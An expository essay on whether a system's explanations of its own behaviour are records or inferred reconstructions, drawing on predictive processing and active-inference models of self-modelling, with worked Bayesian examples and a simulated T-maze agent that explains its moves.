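# Self-Models and Self-Explanation: Whether a System's Account of Its Own Processing Is a Record or a Reconstruction

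## What it means for a self-explanation to be a reconstruction

A self-explanation is a statement by a person or other system about why it acted as it did. Psychologists collect these statements as data, courts and doctors rely on them, and AI developers now ask their systems for them. People have long disputed where the statements come from. Predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, seems to settle this, because it suggests that people infer the reasons for their own behaviour, as they infer most other things, and that their explanations are therefore reconstructions. Whether that follows, and how much it would matter, depends on what "reconstruction" means.

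A tenant who rented a flat last month tells a friend that she chose it for the price. She may remember comparing rents and choosing on that basis. Or she may have forgotten how she decided and be inferring that price was the likeliest reason, because she knows that she is careful with money and that this flat was the cheapest of five. Or she may be inventing the reason in good faith, because her friend asked and people often give price as a reason. She would say the same thing in all three cases, quite possibly with the same confidence.

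"The process" here means the lower-level processing that produced the behaviour, in this case whatever went on in the tenant while she was deciding. A record is a report that a system reads from a stored trace that the process left. A reconstruction is a report that the system infers from available evidence and prior beliefs, and it may well be true. A confabulation is a sincere self-explanation that the process did not constrain.

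### Predictive processing

Predictive processing holds that a brain predicts its inputs with a layered internal model and reduces its prediction errors by revising the model or by acting. *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* (Wiese and Metzinger, 2017), a primer on the theory, describes it as a computational framework, meaning that it concerns what the brain computes. Separate proposals address how neurons might do the computing.

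The theory starts from the problem that an animal senses effects but needs to know their causes. A dark patch on a ceiling may come from a leak, old paint or a shadow. Anyone who knows about leaks can predict what stain a leak would make, but working back from the patch to its cause is hard because several causes can produce the same effect. This is called an inverse problem. According to the theory, the brain solves it by repeatedly predicting effects from possible causes. It guesses a cause, predicts the input that this cause would produce, compares the prediction with the actual input, and revises the guess. The internal model of how hidden causes produce the input is called a generative model, and the mismatch between the predicted and actual input is called the prediction error.

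Wiese and Metzinger illustrate the procedure with a teacher who finds a note on his desk, written in blue fountain-pen ink, calling him an impostor. Three students have such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher picks a suspect, has that student write the same words, and compares the inks. If they differ, he moves on to another student. Wiese and Metzinger point out that a brain has a harder task. It cannot test suspects one at a time, because there may be infinitely many possible causes and the world changes while it guesses. It also needs to learn more from an error than that one suspect is innocent.

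The model has levels. Higher levels track things that are extended in space or change slowly, such as which street one is in, while lower ones track detail. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the errors in return. How far an error changes a belief depends on its precision, the reliability that the system assigns to the signal. (In statistics, precision is the inverse of variance.) In the simplest case, where both the expectation and the signal follow a bell curve, the arithmetic is:

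new estimate = old estimate + [signal precision ÷ (signal precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

Suppose the floor plan leads the tenant to expect a living room of 20 square metres, but it looks like 26 to her. If she treats her eyesight as three times as precise as the plan, she moves her estimate three quarters of the way from 20 to 26, which gives 24.5. At dusk, when she treats the plan as three times as precise as her eyesight, she moves it only a quarter of the way, to 21.5.

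The general rule for such updates is Bayes' rule, p(c | s) = p(s | c) p(c) / p(s), where c is a cause and s a signal. The prior, p(c), is the probability of the cause before the signal arrives. The likelihood, p(s | c), is the probability of the signal given that cause. The posterior, p(c | s), is the probability of the cause after the signal arrives. Calculating the posterior exactly is often intractable, and Wiese and Metzinger present reducing prediction error as a way to approximate it.

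In active inference, which extends the scheme to behaviour, the brain also chooses actions that will make its predictions come true. A policy is a sequence of actions that the system can select.

### Reports of a state and reports of a cause

A brain that models the world has reason to model itself, since its own behaviour causes much of what it perceives. The self-model is the part of the generative model that represents the system, including the causes of its behaviour. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026), in *Remembering what you did*, a review of memory for one's own actions, call it "a simplified schema of one's own cognition". Their example is a person looking for lost keys. He vaguely remembers seeing them in the bedroom, but according to his self-model, he is more likely to have left them in the kitchen, the office or the entrance. He combines the memory with the self-model before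 searching. When he finds the keys in his coat, he revises his self-model to include that he sometimes leaves them there.

A self-report is any statement that a system makes about its own states or processing. A self-explanation is a self-report about a cause. A tenant who says "I am unsure about this flat" is reporting a state. If she says "I chose it for the rent," she is explaining her choice. She is claiming that the rent made the difference, so that she would have decided otherwise if it had been higher. She can be wrong about this even if she is right about every state she was in, including that she noticed the rent and was pleased with it.

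The entry on introspection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science ranks the study of confidence judgments, in which people assess whether their own decisions were good, among the most successful lines of work on metacognition (a system's assessment of its own cognition). People's reports of what caused their attitudes and behaviour have a poorer reputation, which goes back largely to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that even they denied access only to these causes, and thought that people know the attitudes themselves with near certainty. Good results on confidence judgments therefore don't automatically apply to explanations. The cognitive-science entry treats it as an open question whether everyday self-knowledge and introspection of elementary processes lie on one continuum.

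The tenant's statement is also not introspection in the philosophers' usual sense. The Stanford entry restricts that term to states and processes that are happening now or have only just ended. By introspection she could learn that she *now seems to remember* deciding on price, but she could not learn about last month's decision itself.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for reconstruction is short.

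1. A system explains its own behaviour by means of a self-model, and the self-model is a generative model: it represents how reasons produce actions.
2. A generative model yields an explanation when the system runs it in reverse, from the action back to the reason likeliest to have produced it. The output is an inference.
3. A report that a system infers from evidence and prior beliefs is a reconstruction.
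4. Self-explanations are therefore reconstructions and not records.

The clearest source for this reasoning is a simulation paper by the neuroscientists Parr and Pezzulo (2021), *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*. They start from how scientists explain things, which is by comparing rival hypotheses that predict different data and asking which best fits the measurements. Explaining one's own behaviour works the same way, with reasons as the hypotheses and one's own choices as the data. In support, they cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. They conclude more bluntly that "insight is confabulation", but add that sensory data may constrain the confabulation to a greater or lesser extent, and they compare this with the idea that perception is constrained hallucination. Parr and Manohar (2025) later used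 the idea as a title, *Constrained confabulation*.

Parr and Pezzulo use the word in two senses. In the slogan, it covers every explanation of one's own behaviour, including true ones, since they also describe insight as an accurate inference about what caused the behaviour. A few lines later, it refers only to the extreme case in which data do not constrain the explanation at all. A reader who applies the narrower sense to the slogan will conclude that all self-explanation is invention, which the paper does not argue.

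Step 1 is the easiest to dispute because it assumes that every self-explanation comes from the self-model. Mazor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to self-models, describe self-explanation as drawing on a mixture of traces of specific events, beliefs about oneself, and a capacity to make the decision again under the same conditions. The tenant could picture herself back in the flat and notice what draws her. She would then be using the process that made the choice rather than a simplified model of it. A defender of the argument can reply that traces are partial and noisy, so reading one is itself an inference. That is reasonable, but if reading a trace counts as inference, step 4 no longer excludes the trace, and the contrast with records becomes much weaker.

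Step 2 also rests on the contested claim that an organism has no direct access to its environment or its body and must infer both. Wiese and Metzinger list this claim as a feature of only some accounts, and supporters of predictive processing disagree about it. Applying it to an organism's own decisions further assumes that one part of a brain is related to another roughly as the brain is related to the world.

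People could infer their own reasons without noticing, so the popular objection that reasons do not *feel* inferred carries little weight. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a comparison with expert chess. To an expert player, the strength of a move seems simply visible, although seeing it takes a great deal of tacit theory. People have a lifetime of practice in attributing mental states, so their inferences about themselves could feel just as immediate.

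### What "post-hoc reconstruction" can mean

Even if all four steps hold, people who call self-explanations "post-hoc reconstructions" may mean any of several things: that the explanation came after the behaviour, that the system inferred it instead of reading it from a record, or that it would have been the same whatever process had produced the behaviour.

The argument leaves open whether a self-explanation comes before or after the choice it explains. In Parr and Pezzulo's account, the higher level of the model first tries to predict which policies the agent will select, and only later serves to explain them. The tenant could have said "I'll take whichever is cheapest" on the way to the first viewing, and the same self-model would have produced that statement. Coming afterwards is not much of a fault anyway, since shopkeepers trust till receipts that are printed after the sale. On accounts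 that treat introspection as the detection of a mental state, the judgment also naturally comes a moment after the state.

If its premises hold, the argument supports the claim that self-explanations are inferred. But an inference can depend closely on the thing it is about. A doctor infers a fracture from an X-ray, and if the bone had been sound, the X-ray and therefore the diagnosis would have been different. Memory research within active inference suggests the same. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026), in *The active construction of past episodes*, deny that people are "passive recorders" of what happens to them, but in their model the brain stores a compressed representation of an event and later rebuilds the event from it. Recall in this model is reconstructive but still depends on what happened.

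Independence from the process is a much stronger claim, and a small calculation shows how far it is from mere inference. Say that either the price or the light decided the matter. The tenant knows her habits, and her self-model gives price a prior probability of 0.8 and light 0.2. Say also that when light decides, it leaves her nine times in ten with a memory of going back for a second look at the living room, and that when price decides, she has such a memory only one time in ten. If she has the memory, Bayes' rule gives

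p(light | memory) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

and she answers "the light". If she does not have it, the probability of price rises to about 0.97 and she answers "the price". Both answers are inferences and her prior shapes both. Yet she will answer "the light" in nine out of ten cases where light decided and in only one out of ten where price did.

If the memory is instead equally likely whether or not price drove her decision, the posterior for price stays at 0.8 with or without the memory, and she answers "the price" every time. She uses the same rule and prior as before and is just as sincere, but a friend who already knows her habits learns nothing from her answer about this particular decision. Her explanation becomes uninformative about the process only when her evidence no longer depends on that process.

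Something similar happens in certain memory disorders. Mazor and colleagues describe confabulation in amnesic patients as "reconstruction without recall". In their account, the retrieved memory is corrupted but a sense of familiarity survives, and the self-model fills in the rest. When asked what they did yesterday, patients in hospital often describe their routine from before admission. These are false reports of what they did rather than why they did it, but Mazor and colleagues propose that they come from a prior with hardly any evidence to correct it.

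### Tracking, accuracy and privileged access

A report tracks a process if the report would have been different had the process been different. Parr and Pezzulo discuss a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that makes this exact. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y once someone has intervened to fix x. The tenant's report tracks her decision if P("the light" | do(light decides)) differs from P("the light" | do(price decides)). The two values are 0.9 and 0.1 with the informative memory, assuming that the decision produces the memory, and both are zero with the uninformative one. The gap between the two values is one measure of how closely the report tracks the decision.

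The intervention is needed because a conditional probability does not by itself show what causes what. Bayes' rule is symmetrical, as Parr and Pezzulo note. Thrifty people tend to choose flats based on price, and they also tend to say that they did. Because thrift causes both, stated and real reasons could match quite well across a city even if nobody's statement drew on the decision. In that case, if we intervened to make one thrifty tenant choose based on the light instead, she would still say "the price".

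For the same reason, accuracy is a poor guide to tracking. If the tenant's prior is well founded, she is right 80 per cent of the time with no useful memory and 90 per cent with a good one, so her reports can be fairly accurate without tracking the process. Reports can also track the process even when they are often wrong. If someone always says "the location" when the reason was the light, and "the price" when it was the price, a listener who knows this can still learn which process was at work. To measure accuracy, an investigator needs evidence about the process other than the report. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the usual practice, which is to treat reports as data but favour the best model from behavioural and neural evidence where the two conflict.

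A system has privileged access when it can use information about its own processing that an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. A friend who came to the viewing also saw the tenant go back to the living room, and could reach the tenant's answer from the same evidence. The tenant's explanation would then track her decision without privileged access. She would have privileged access to a flicker of pleasure that never showed on her face, though she might misread it. Tracking roughly corresponds to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's detection condition for introspection, which many philosophers accept and some reject. This condition requires the judgment to depend causally on a state that was already there. Privileged access roughly corresponds to the encyclopedia's first-person condition, which nearly all accept and which requires a process that yields knowledge only of one's own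 mind.

A test for privileged access needs an observer control, which compares the self-explanation with the explanation an outsider gives after seeing the same behaviour. A strict test of whether the explanation tracks the process has to change the process while keeping the visible behaviour the same. For example, a tenant might take the same flat once for the price and once for the light. The argument from predictive processing cannot replace either test, because it describes only how a self-model combines a prior with a likelihood, and that description holds whether the self-model has ample evidence from the decision or none.

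## How a higher level models a lower one

The argument for reconstruction assumes that people have a self-model. Theorists have proposed quite different ways a brain could build one. The proposals differ mainly in what information the higher level receives about the lower one, and in what signal shows that a prediction about the lower level was wrong.

### Double bookkeeping

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy sketched one design in *The Predictive Mind* (2013). People's own experiences can surprise them, as when a pain is sharper than expected or a colour stronger. Hohwy concluded from this that the brain has expectations about experiences as well as about the world, and he added a second hierarchy, beside the perceptual one, to predict experiences. A low level in it might predict how the view will change as one turns one's head, and a higher level how colours will shift over an afternoon as the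 light fades.

He compares this to double bookkeeping, in which a firm enters every transaction in two accounts. Both hierarchies depend on the same sensory signals, but the perceptual one receives them directly, while the experiential one receives the results of perceptual inference. The experiential hierarchy predicts what an experience will be like, and the actual experience corrects it.

People rarely notice errors in the second account because the brain can usually attribute them to something in the environment. Sometimes it can't, as when a woman switches on a lamp she knows is very bright and it dazzles her more than she expected. Her brain predicted the incoming light correctly, so revising its model of the lamp would make the model fit the signals less well, and any action that changed the signals would create a new error. Her brain can only revise its expectation of how such a light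 feels.

Hohwy says little about the mechanism, and his design covers only experiences. The tenant in the previous section might learn from it that viewing flats tires her more than she expects, but not why she rented one.

### Predicting one's own actions

In 2018 the philosopher Lukas Schwengerer extended the design to beliefs and desires. Assuming that the brain only makes predictions, he treats beliefs as predictions that the brain revises to fit the world, and desires as predictions that it acts to fulfil. He uses precision to distinguish believing from merely imagining, with sensory errors counting heavily against a belief but hardly at all against something imagined. In his view, "a single belief" is a convenient name for a pattern among many small predictions.

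The difficulty with this extension is finding something to check the second hierarchy's predictions against. Hohwy's design compares the expected experience with the actual one, but Schwengerer's second hierarchy predicts what the first will predict. A mechanism could read off the first hierarchy's predictions and compare them, but this would amount to an inner sense for observing one's own mind, which Schwengerer wants to do without, so he uses behaviour instead. A brain reduces its prediction errors partly by acting, so a prediction about what it will predict is also a prediction about what the body will do. The second hierarchy can therefore predict an action as the sights and bodily sensations it should produce, and the error is the mismatch between that prediction and what the person actually does.

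Such an error is ambiguous, since a person may act unexpectedly only because she has misread the world. Under Schwengerer's rule, the second hierarchy learns from a surprising action when the first hierarchy has little error of its own. If the first has also gone wrong, the second does not revise its model, because its error may have come from the first.

He illustrates the design with an experiment on the odd lurch that people feel on a broken escalator. Reynolds and Bronstein (2003) had subjects walk from a fixed platform onto a moving sled twenty times. After about five trials they had adapted by walking faster, and soon they also leaned forward. The experimenters then told them clearly that the sled would stay still, asked whether they had understood, and had them walk onto it ten more times. The subjects still compensated for a movement that did not happen. Most of them spontaneously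 expressed surprise and amusement. When questioned, all confirmed that they had understood and believed the warning.

On Schwengerer's reading, the first hierarchy had learned from the earlier trials, so it continued to predict a moving sled and prepared the body for it. The second hierarchy also took the warning into account and predicted that the first would now predict a stationary sled. A subject who said she knew the sled was still was drawing on the second hierarchy, which also led her to expect an ordinary step. Her lurch contradicted that expectation. Her report was sincere, but it misdescribed what was controlling her legs.

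The experiment is consistent with this design but is only weak evidence for it. Reynolds and Bronstein explained the effect as a dissociation between the declarative system, which holds what people can state, and the procedural system, which holds skills and habits. On their account, the subjects did believe that the sled was still, but their walking did not depend on that belief. Schwengerer disagrees because he counts behaviour as better evidence of belief than a report, which is partly a decision about how to use the word "belief". The experiment also does not show the learning that his design requires. The needless compensation produced sensations that the first hierarchy had not predicted, so by his own rule the second hierarchy had nothing to revise.

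The design does explain how a mistake about oneself can last. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes an administrator who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, while her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. Each decision should produce an error in her second hierarchy. But if her brain assigns a high enough probability that she is fair, it will treat the error as a false alarm, and she will go on thinking she is unbiased.

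Schwengerer calls his account promising but incomplete. He says it still needs to better explain how ordinary beliefs relate to the brain's predictions, how the second hierarchy develops in children, and how the scheme applies to different kinds of mental state. It also mainly explains how people know *what* they believe. A hierarchy that predicts actions from beliefs and desires could presumably run in reverse to give a reason for an action, as Parr and Pezzulo's simulated agent does, but Schwengerer does not develop this idea.

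### The self as a set of hidden causes

Hohwy and Michael (2017), in *Why should any body have a self?*, propose that the self is a set of hidden causes of behaviour inside the organism, and that the brain infers them the same way it infers hidden causes in the outside world.

Their argument begins with the body. A brain that left its own body out of its model would predict its sensations badly. If a light keeps vanishing, someone may be waving a hand in front of it, or the viewer may be blinking. If a chair has started to creak, its owner may have put on weight. Leaving out causes deeper inside would also make the brain's predictions worse. If a sociable man notices that he keeps leaving parties early, he may be growing introverted or depressed, he may have developed a social phobia, or the parties may have got worse. These hypotheses predict different things about the coming months, so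 he can test them.

The self-model in this account receives evidence about what the body does and what results. It predicts behaviour over periods from seconds to years, and changes when those predictions are wrong. Hohwy and Michael compare character traits to seasons. Nobody perceives a season the way they perceive rain, but knowing the season helps to predict rain. They imagine a person who loves ice cream and often eats it, except for a couple of months after a New Year's resolution. If he goes without it one summer day, his self-model should treat this as noise. A model that adjusted to every such accident would overfit, while one that smoothed out too much would miss real patterns.

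A self-model of this kind explains an action as an instance of a general pattern. When the man says he had an ice cream because he loves ice cream, he will usually be right. But he may well say the same thing on the one afternoon when he took it only to be polite, because a trait he has had for years carries little information about why he acted on a particular day. The self-model could detect the exception only with evidence specific to that afternoon.

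People can also gather evidence about themselves by acting. Someone who suspects that her fear of heights is fading can test this by going up a tall building. Hohwy and Michael argue that even avoiding such evidence takes self-knowledge. For example, a man might keep attending Schönberg concerts although he does not think of himself as a fan of atonal music. He could remove the discrepancy by moving somewhere without such concerts, but to choose the right place he would have to recognise that he tends to go to them whenever he can.

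The self-model also guides what a person does next, so it becomes one of the causes it represents. Hohwy and Michael recognize that this could leave it unconstrained, and they respond by drawing on child development. Children interpret the adults around them as agents with beliefs and goals, imitate them, and gradually become the kind of agent their interpretations describe. This would explain why a self-model tends to be right in outline, but it would not make any particular claim true, and Hohwy and Michael accept that people can be wrong about whether they are generous or hot-tempered. They add that other people can dispute such claims because they have overlapping evidence, as the man's friends do, having also seen him leave the parties.

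### Predicting one's own thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, proposes in his essay series *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024) that the algorithm by which a brain learns to predict its input also learns to predict when the brain's concepts will become active. For example, a baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, and later comes to expect cars when she looks at a street.

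If a brain could only watch, its learning algorithm would model only the outside world, because its concept of a car would become active only when the senses detected something related to cars. But brains also direct attention and movement. A man may think of cars because it has just occurred to him to go for a drive, or because he is anxious about them, and facts about streets don't predict these thoughts. To predict them, the algorithm has to model what goes on in his head. Byrnes argues that people's intuitive ideas of awareness and deciding come from this modeling.

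In this design the learner receives the activity of its own concepts, predicts when they will become active, and corrects itself when its predictions are wrong. If it really works on internal activity, this would give it evidence that no observer of behaviour has. One reader of the series doubted that it does, arguing that expecting cars at the sight of a street helps to predict what one will see, whereas predicting that one will worry about screws does not make any screws appear. Another reader replied that a cluster of neurons responds the same way whether the world or the brain itself activated it, so it will learn to predict both. That reply assumes that brains apply predictive learning to internal activity by default. A third reader asked whether the algorithm has data that directly represent the brain's processing or must infer the processing from its effects on the senses. Byrnes declined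 to answer, partly because he did not know the complete answer and partly because he thought the question might bear on dangerous AI capabilities.

He is more definite about when a self-model is right. He calls a model veridical if it corresponds to the thing it models, and insists on specifying what that thing is. His example is the Spinning Dancer, an optical illusion in which a flat silhouette looks like a woman turning on one leg. The turning woman is not a veridical model of the pixels on the screen, because nothing there rotates in three dimensions. A reader objected that if the artist made the image from a rotating computer model, one of the two directions people see may match that model's rotation.

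An idea about the mind can also describe behaviour well and physical structure badly. People tend to think of awareness as a container with room for one thought at a time. Byrnes considers this a fairly good model of a real limit, because the cortex cannot pursue two trains of thought at once. It would be useless as a description of brain anatomy. He also imagines a concept that faithfully captures how an algorithm behaves but represents it as a spirit floating in the room, a location that would correspond to nothing.

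When the tenant says she chose her flat for the price, she may likewise be right about a pattern in her choices (she would have turned the flat down at a higher rent) but wrong about the steps her brain took to reach the decision. Anyone checking her explanation must first settle whether she is describing the pattern or the steps.

### Passing inferred states upward

In many active-inference models, the higher level receives the lower level's conclusions themselves. *‘Seeing the Dark’* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which higher levels supply context to lower ones and receive evidence from them.

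*Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* simulates an agent that must identify a scene from patterns of moving dots. The agent's higher level predicts a direction of motion from its current estimates of the scene and of where the agent is looking. The lower level uses this prediction as its prior, samples the dots, and updates its beliefs. It then passes its final probabilities for each direction to the higher level, which treats them as an observation. In this simulation both levels model the world, but the same structure can produce a self-model if the higher level uses what it receives to infer the condition of the lower level.

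In 2021, Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues built a model of wandering attention in which higher levels model lower ones. According to *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), the model's second level has two states, focused and distracted, which control how precisely the first level links its observations to their causes. When the agent becomes aware that it is distracted, it can redirect its attention, which philosophers such as Thomas Metzinger would call a mental action. A third level represents whether this awareness is high or low, and controls the precision of the second level's evidence. In a simulated listening task with occasional odd tones, the agent spent longer distracted when its awareness was low. The simulation shows that such a design can work, but it is not evidence that brains use one, since the modellers chose the states and the links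 between them.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, propose using the same three-level model to build AI systems that explain their own decisions. Each level would take the inferred states of the level below as data, so the system would make inferences about its own inferences. A language model could then put the results into words. As a precedent, they cite a simulated agent from 2019 that reports its emotional states. They also argue that people can audit such a system because its designers have labelled the factors in its generative model. The proposal includes no test of whether the explanations would be correct. The designers' ability to read the labels does not give the system access to them, and turning inferred states into sentences could introduce errors.

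A higher level's explanations also depend on how much information the lower level passes up. Bauermeister and Lanillos (2022), in *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*, describe an agent that monitors how reliable its own action model is. If the model worked well in one trial, the agent raises a variable called valence, which sets how much weight the model gets in the next. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2019) proposes a state above perception that signals only the probability that the lower levels contain anything. A person could use such signals to report that she trusts her plan or that she saw something, but not to explain why she made a choice, because a single reliability value is compatible with many reasons.

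### What an outsider could also infer

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, formalize the difference between inferring one's states from outside evidence and receiving them. They divide the world into a system's internal states μ, the external states η, and a boundary of sensory states s and active states a, through which all influence between inside and outside passes. Strictly, each symbol stands for a whole history of states. The internal states encode beliefs about the external ones. In a metacognitive system, some higher-level internal states μ₂ also encode beliefs about lower-level internal states μ₁.

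In their example of what they call passive metacognition, the lower level can affect the higher one only by way of the outer boundary. It follows that

μ₂ ⊥ (η, a, μ₁) | s

which means that for any given sensory states, the higher level is statistically independent of the lower one. The belief that it holds about the lower level comes from P(μ₁ | s), the probability of each lower-level state given the sensory evidence.

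Their other main case puts one system inside another, with a second boundary between the two levels. The lower level acts directly on the inner system's sensory states s₂, and the inner system can adjust the lower level through active states a₂, for instance by changing that level's precision. The inner system's belief about the lower level comes from P(μ₁ | s₂, a₂).

This affects tracking. Suppose two processes would lead a person to the same action and give her exactly the same sensations. If her self-model is passive, swapping one process for the other leaves s unchanged, so her explanation stays the same. If her self-model has an inner boundary, s₂ can differ between the two cases, and so can her explanation. Whether her explanation does differ depends on how much information s₂ carries and how noisy it is.

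A self-model informed and corrected only by behaviour is in much the same position as a companion who goes everywhere with the person. The companion may become very good at explaining the person's behaviour, but the person may still do better because she has seen more of it. A passive self-model in Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's sense can have a further advantage, because its sensory states (s) can include a racing heart or a tense muscle that nobody else notices. This privileged access is limited, because it gives information about the decision only through the decision's effects on the body.

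Schwengerer's design falls partly on both sides. Only action corrects his second hierarchy, but he also says that the brain bases its second-order predictions on its fine-grained first-order ones, and he thinks this makes self-knowledge more accurate than knowledge of others. The second hierarchy could then register differences that never show in behaviour, but it would have had little training in describing them correctly. Two self-models that always predict the same actions would receive the same corrections, even if one of them had the person's reasons wrong.

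To explain its behaviour by its own states, a system must also represent a link between the two. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa take up an example from Friston and colleagues, a fish that has beliefs about its movements but none about its internal states. An observer sees the fish hunting. In the fish's own model, the water simply happens to carry it towards food. They propose to measure a system's sense of agency as

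D_KL[Q(μ₁, a₁) ‖ Q(μ₁) Q(a₁)]

where Q stands for the system's beliefs and a₁ for the lower level's actions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is zero if the system believes that its internal states and its actions are independent, and it rises with the strength of the link that the system believes in. A confabulator could score high on this measure, because it does not depend on whether the believed link is the real one.

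More levels can be added, each modelling the one below, but each makes the whole model more complex and must improve its predictions enough to justify this. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa therefore expect the number of levels to be finite, and conjecture that there is always an innermost level that no other level models. If they are right, an explanation that draws on the innermost level can never fully account for how that level arrived at it. Their paper is purely theoretical, and leaves simulating such systems and establishing the exact conditions under which they exist to later work.

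### The objection that there is no detached model

Some supporters of predictive processing reject the idea that a model inside the head represents the self from a distance. Venter (2018), in *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, calls this idea conservative and attributes it to Hohwy. It puts a boundary between the mind and everything else, including the person's own body, so the brain has to infer the body as the prisoners in Plato's cave infer objects from their shadows. Venter prefers the radical view, in which people perceive themselves through a continuous coupling of perception and action that involves the body, without having to reconstruct the self from evidence.

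Venter's main argument concerns errors in identifying oneself. A woman who watches herself in a mirror as she reaches for a coffee mug could mistake herself for someone else, but Venter argues that she could not make that mistake if she went by the feeling in her own arm. People with somatoparaphrenia may deny that one of their arms belongs to them, but even they are not wrong about who is denying it. Venter concludes that people do not infer the self as subject, the one who perceives and acts. In her view, Hohwy and Michael overlook this when they treat the self as another hidden cause.

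Hohwy replies in the blog post *Prediction error minimization and embodiment* that his theory is "deeply inferentialist" but still gives the body and action a central role. The self-model he describes with Michael learns by acting and then shapes further action. He could also treat the feeling in the woman's arm as evidence that only she has. That would explain why her access to herself differs from her access to others, but not why she can't be wrong about who is reaching, since inferences can normally be wrong.

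Only a stronger form of the objection threatens the argument for reconstruction. Some enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's interactions with its surroundings, reject internal representations altogether, so on their view there is no self-model to produce explanations. Schlicht and Venter (2019) attribute this view to Hutto and Myin but adopt a representational reading for their own paper. Venter also grants that a person can infer her own beliefs and desires when she considers herself as an object, and people usually cite beliefs and desires as their reasons. The woman at the mirror may be unable to doubt that she is the one reaching for the mug, but she can still be wrong about whether she wants to drink from it or clear it away.

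## A simulated agent that explains its own moves

Nobody can list everything that went into a person's choice, so it is hard to check whether her self-model identifies the right reason. With a simulated agent, researchers can look up every quantity that produced the choice and compare it with the reason the agent gives. Parr and Pezzulo built such an agent for their 2021 paper. They use a modest working definition of understanding, in which a machine understands why it acted if it can infer a reason and state it when asked. In a footnote, they limit reasons to hypotheses about behaviour that an agent can put into words and that a listener would recognise as reasons.

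### The maze and the question

The agent starts in the centre of a T-shaped maze. One of the left and right arms holds a reward and the other holds something unpleasant, but at first the agent doesn't know which. A cue in the third arm shows where the reward is. The agent can't leave the left or right arm once it has entered, so it must use its first move either to gamble on one of them or to look at the cue. Modellers often use this maze. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, a guide to a software library, describes it as a minimal task that requires an agent to balance exploring against exploiting what it knows.

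After the maze, the agent receives an instruction to explain either its first or its second move. It replies by filling in a sentence template with whether it knew where the reward was, which side the reward was on, what it did, and where it went.

The agent's generative model has two levels, and its "beliefs" are the probabilities it assigns to the states in them. The lower level changes quickly and represents the agent's location, the side the reward is on, and the words of the question and the answer. The higher level changes slowly and represents the stage of the session (solving the maze, listening or answering), the first and second moves, the side the reward is on, and which move the question concerns. Only these higher-level facts carry over from the maze to the answer.

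While the agent is listening or answering, its model disconnects the maze, so the agent expects to see only the centre and to receive neither the reward nor the unpleasant outcome, wherever it believes it is.

### How the agent chooses its moves

Before the agent has observed anything, it rates each policy π (here a sequence of moves) as follows, where h stands for the states of the higher level:

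ln P(π | h) = ln E(π | h) − G(π | h) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities of all the policies add up to one. E is the habit term, a weight that a policy receives because of the context, whatever its consequences. G is the expected free energy, which works as a cost. Leaving out h for brevity:

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + average of H[P(o | x)]

Here o stands for the outcomes the agent may observe and x for the hidden states of the lower level. Q(o | π) is what the agent expects to observe if it follows the policy, and P(o | C) is what it prefers to observe. Active inference treats preferences as a kind of expectation. For example, a mouse assigns a high probability to finding cheese and acts so that it does. The first term is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the expected outcomes differ more from the preferred ones. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.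 The second term grows when the outcomes would reveal little about the hidden states.

Rearranging the formula separates the two motives more cleanly:

G(π) = −(average of ln P(o | C)) − (H[Q(o | π)] − average of H[P(o | x)])

The first bracket measures how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences, and the second measures how much the agent expects to learn. If both sides are equally likely and the cue is reliable, the agent gains one bit of information by visiting the cue, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It would learn just as much by entering an arm, but with an even chance of the unpleasant outcome.

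Parr and Pezzulo illustrate preference, curiosity and habit with a restaurant meal. A hungry person goes to the restaurant because she expects to be full afterwards. She reads the menu because she is unsure what is on offer, and she orders the same dish as last time because she is in the same place again.

During the run, the agent also raises the probability of policies that fit its observations so far. Each policy covers the whole sequence of moves, so the same estimate serves as both a plan for the moves ahead and a memory of those already made.

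### From the cue to the answer

At first the agent considers the reward equally likely to be on either side and favours the many policies that begin with a visit to the cue. The cue then shows that the reward is on the right. With nothing left to find out, only the agent's preference for the reward matters, and this favours the single policy of visiting the cue and then the right arm. The agent follows it and finds the reward. Because it has observed itself in both places, it becomes confident that it has followed this policy.

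The simulated agent seems to infer even its own moves. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that have access to their past actions from agents that must infer them. The policies of the second kind therefore include past moves as well as future ones. Parr and Pezzulo's description of their agent fits this second kind.

When the maze stage ends, the lower level passes its conclusions up. The higher level now represents a first move to the cue, a second move to the right, and a reward on the right, and these beliefs become the priors for the next stages. The agent hears the question and adds which move it concerns. It then answers by choosing, at each step, the word o with the highest

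average of ln P(o | x)

under its current beliefs. In other words, it predicts what it will hear itself say and says it, much as reflexes in active inference carry out a predicted movement.

Parr and Pezzulo ran this simulation twice and changed only the question. When asked about its first move, the agent said it went to the cue to explore because it did not know where the reward was. When asked about its second, it said it knew the reward was on the right and went there to find it. Both answers were true, since its beliefs were evenly split when it set out for the cue and settled when it set out for the right arm.

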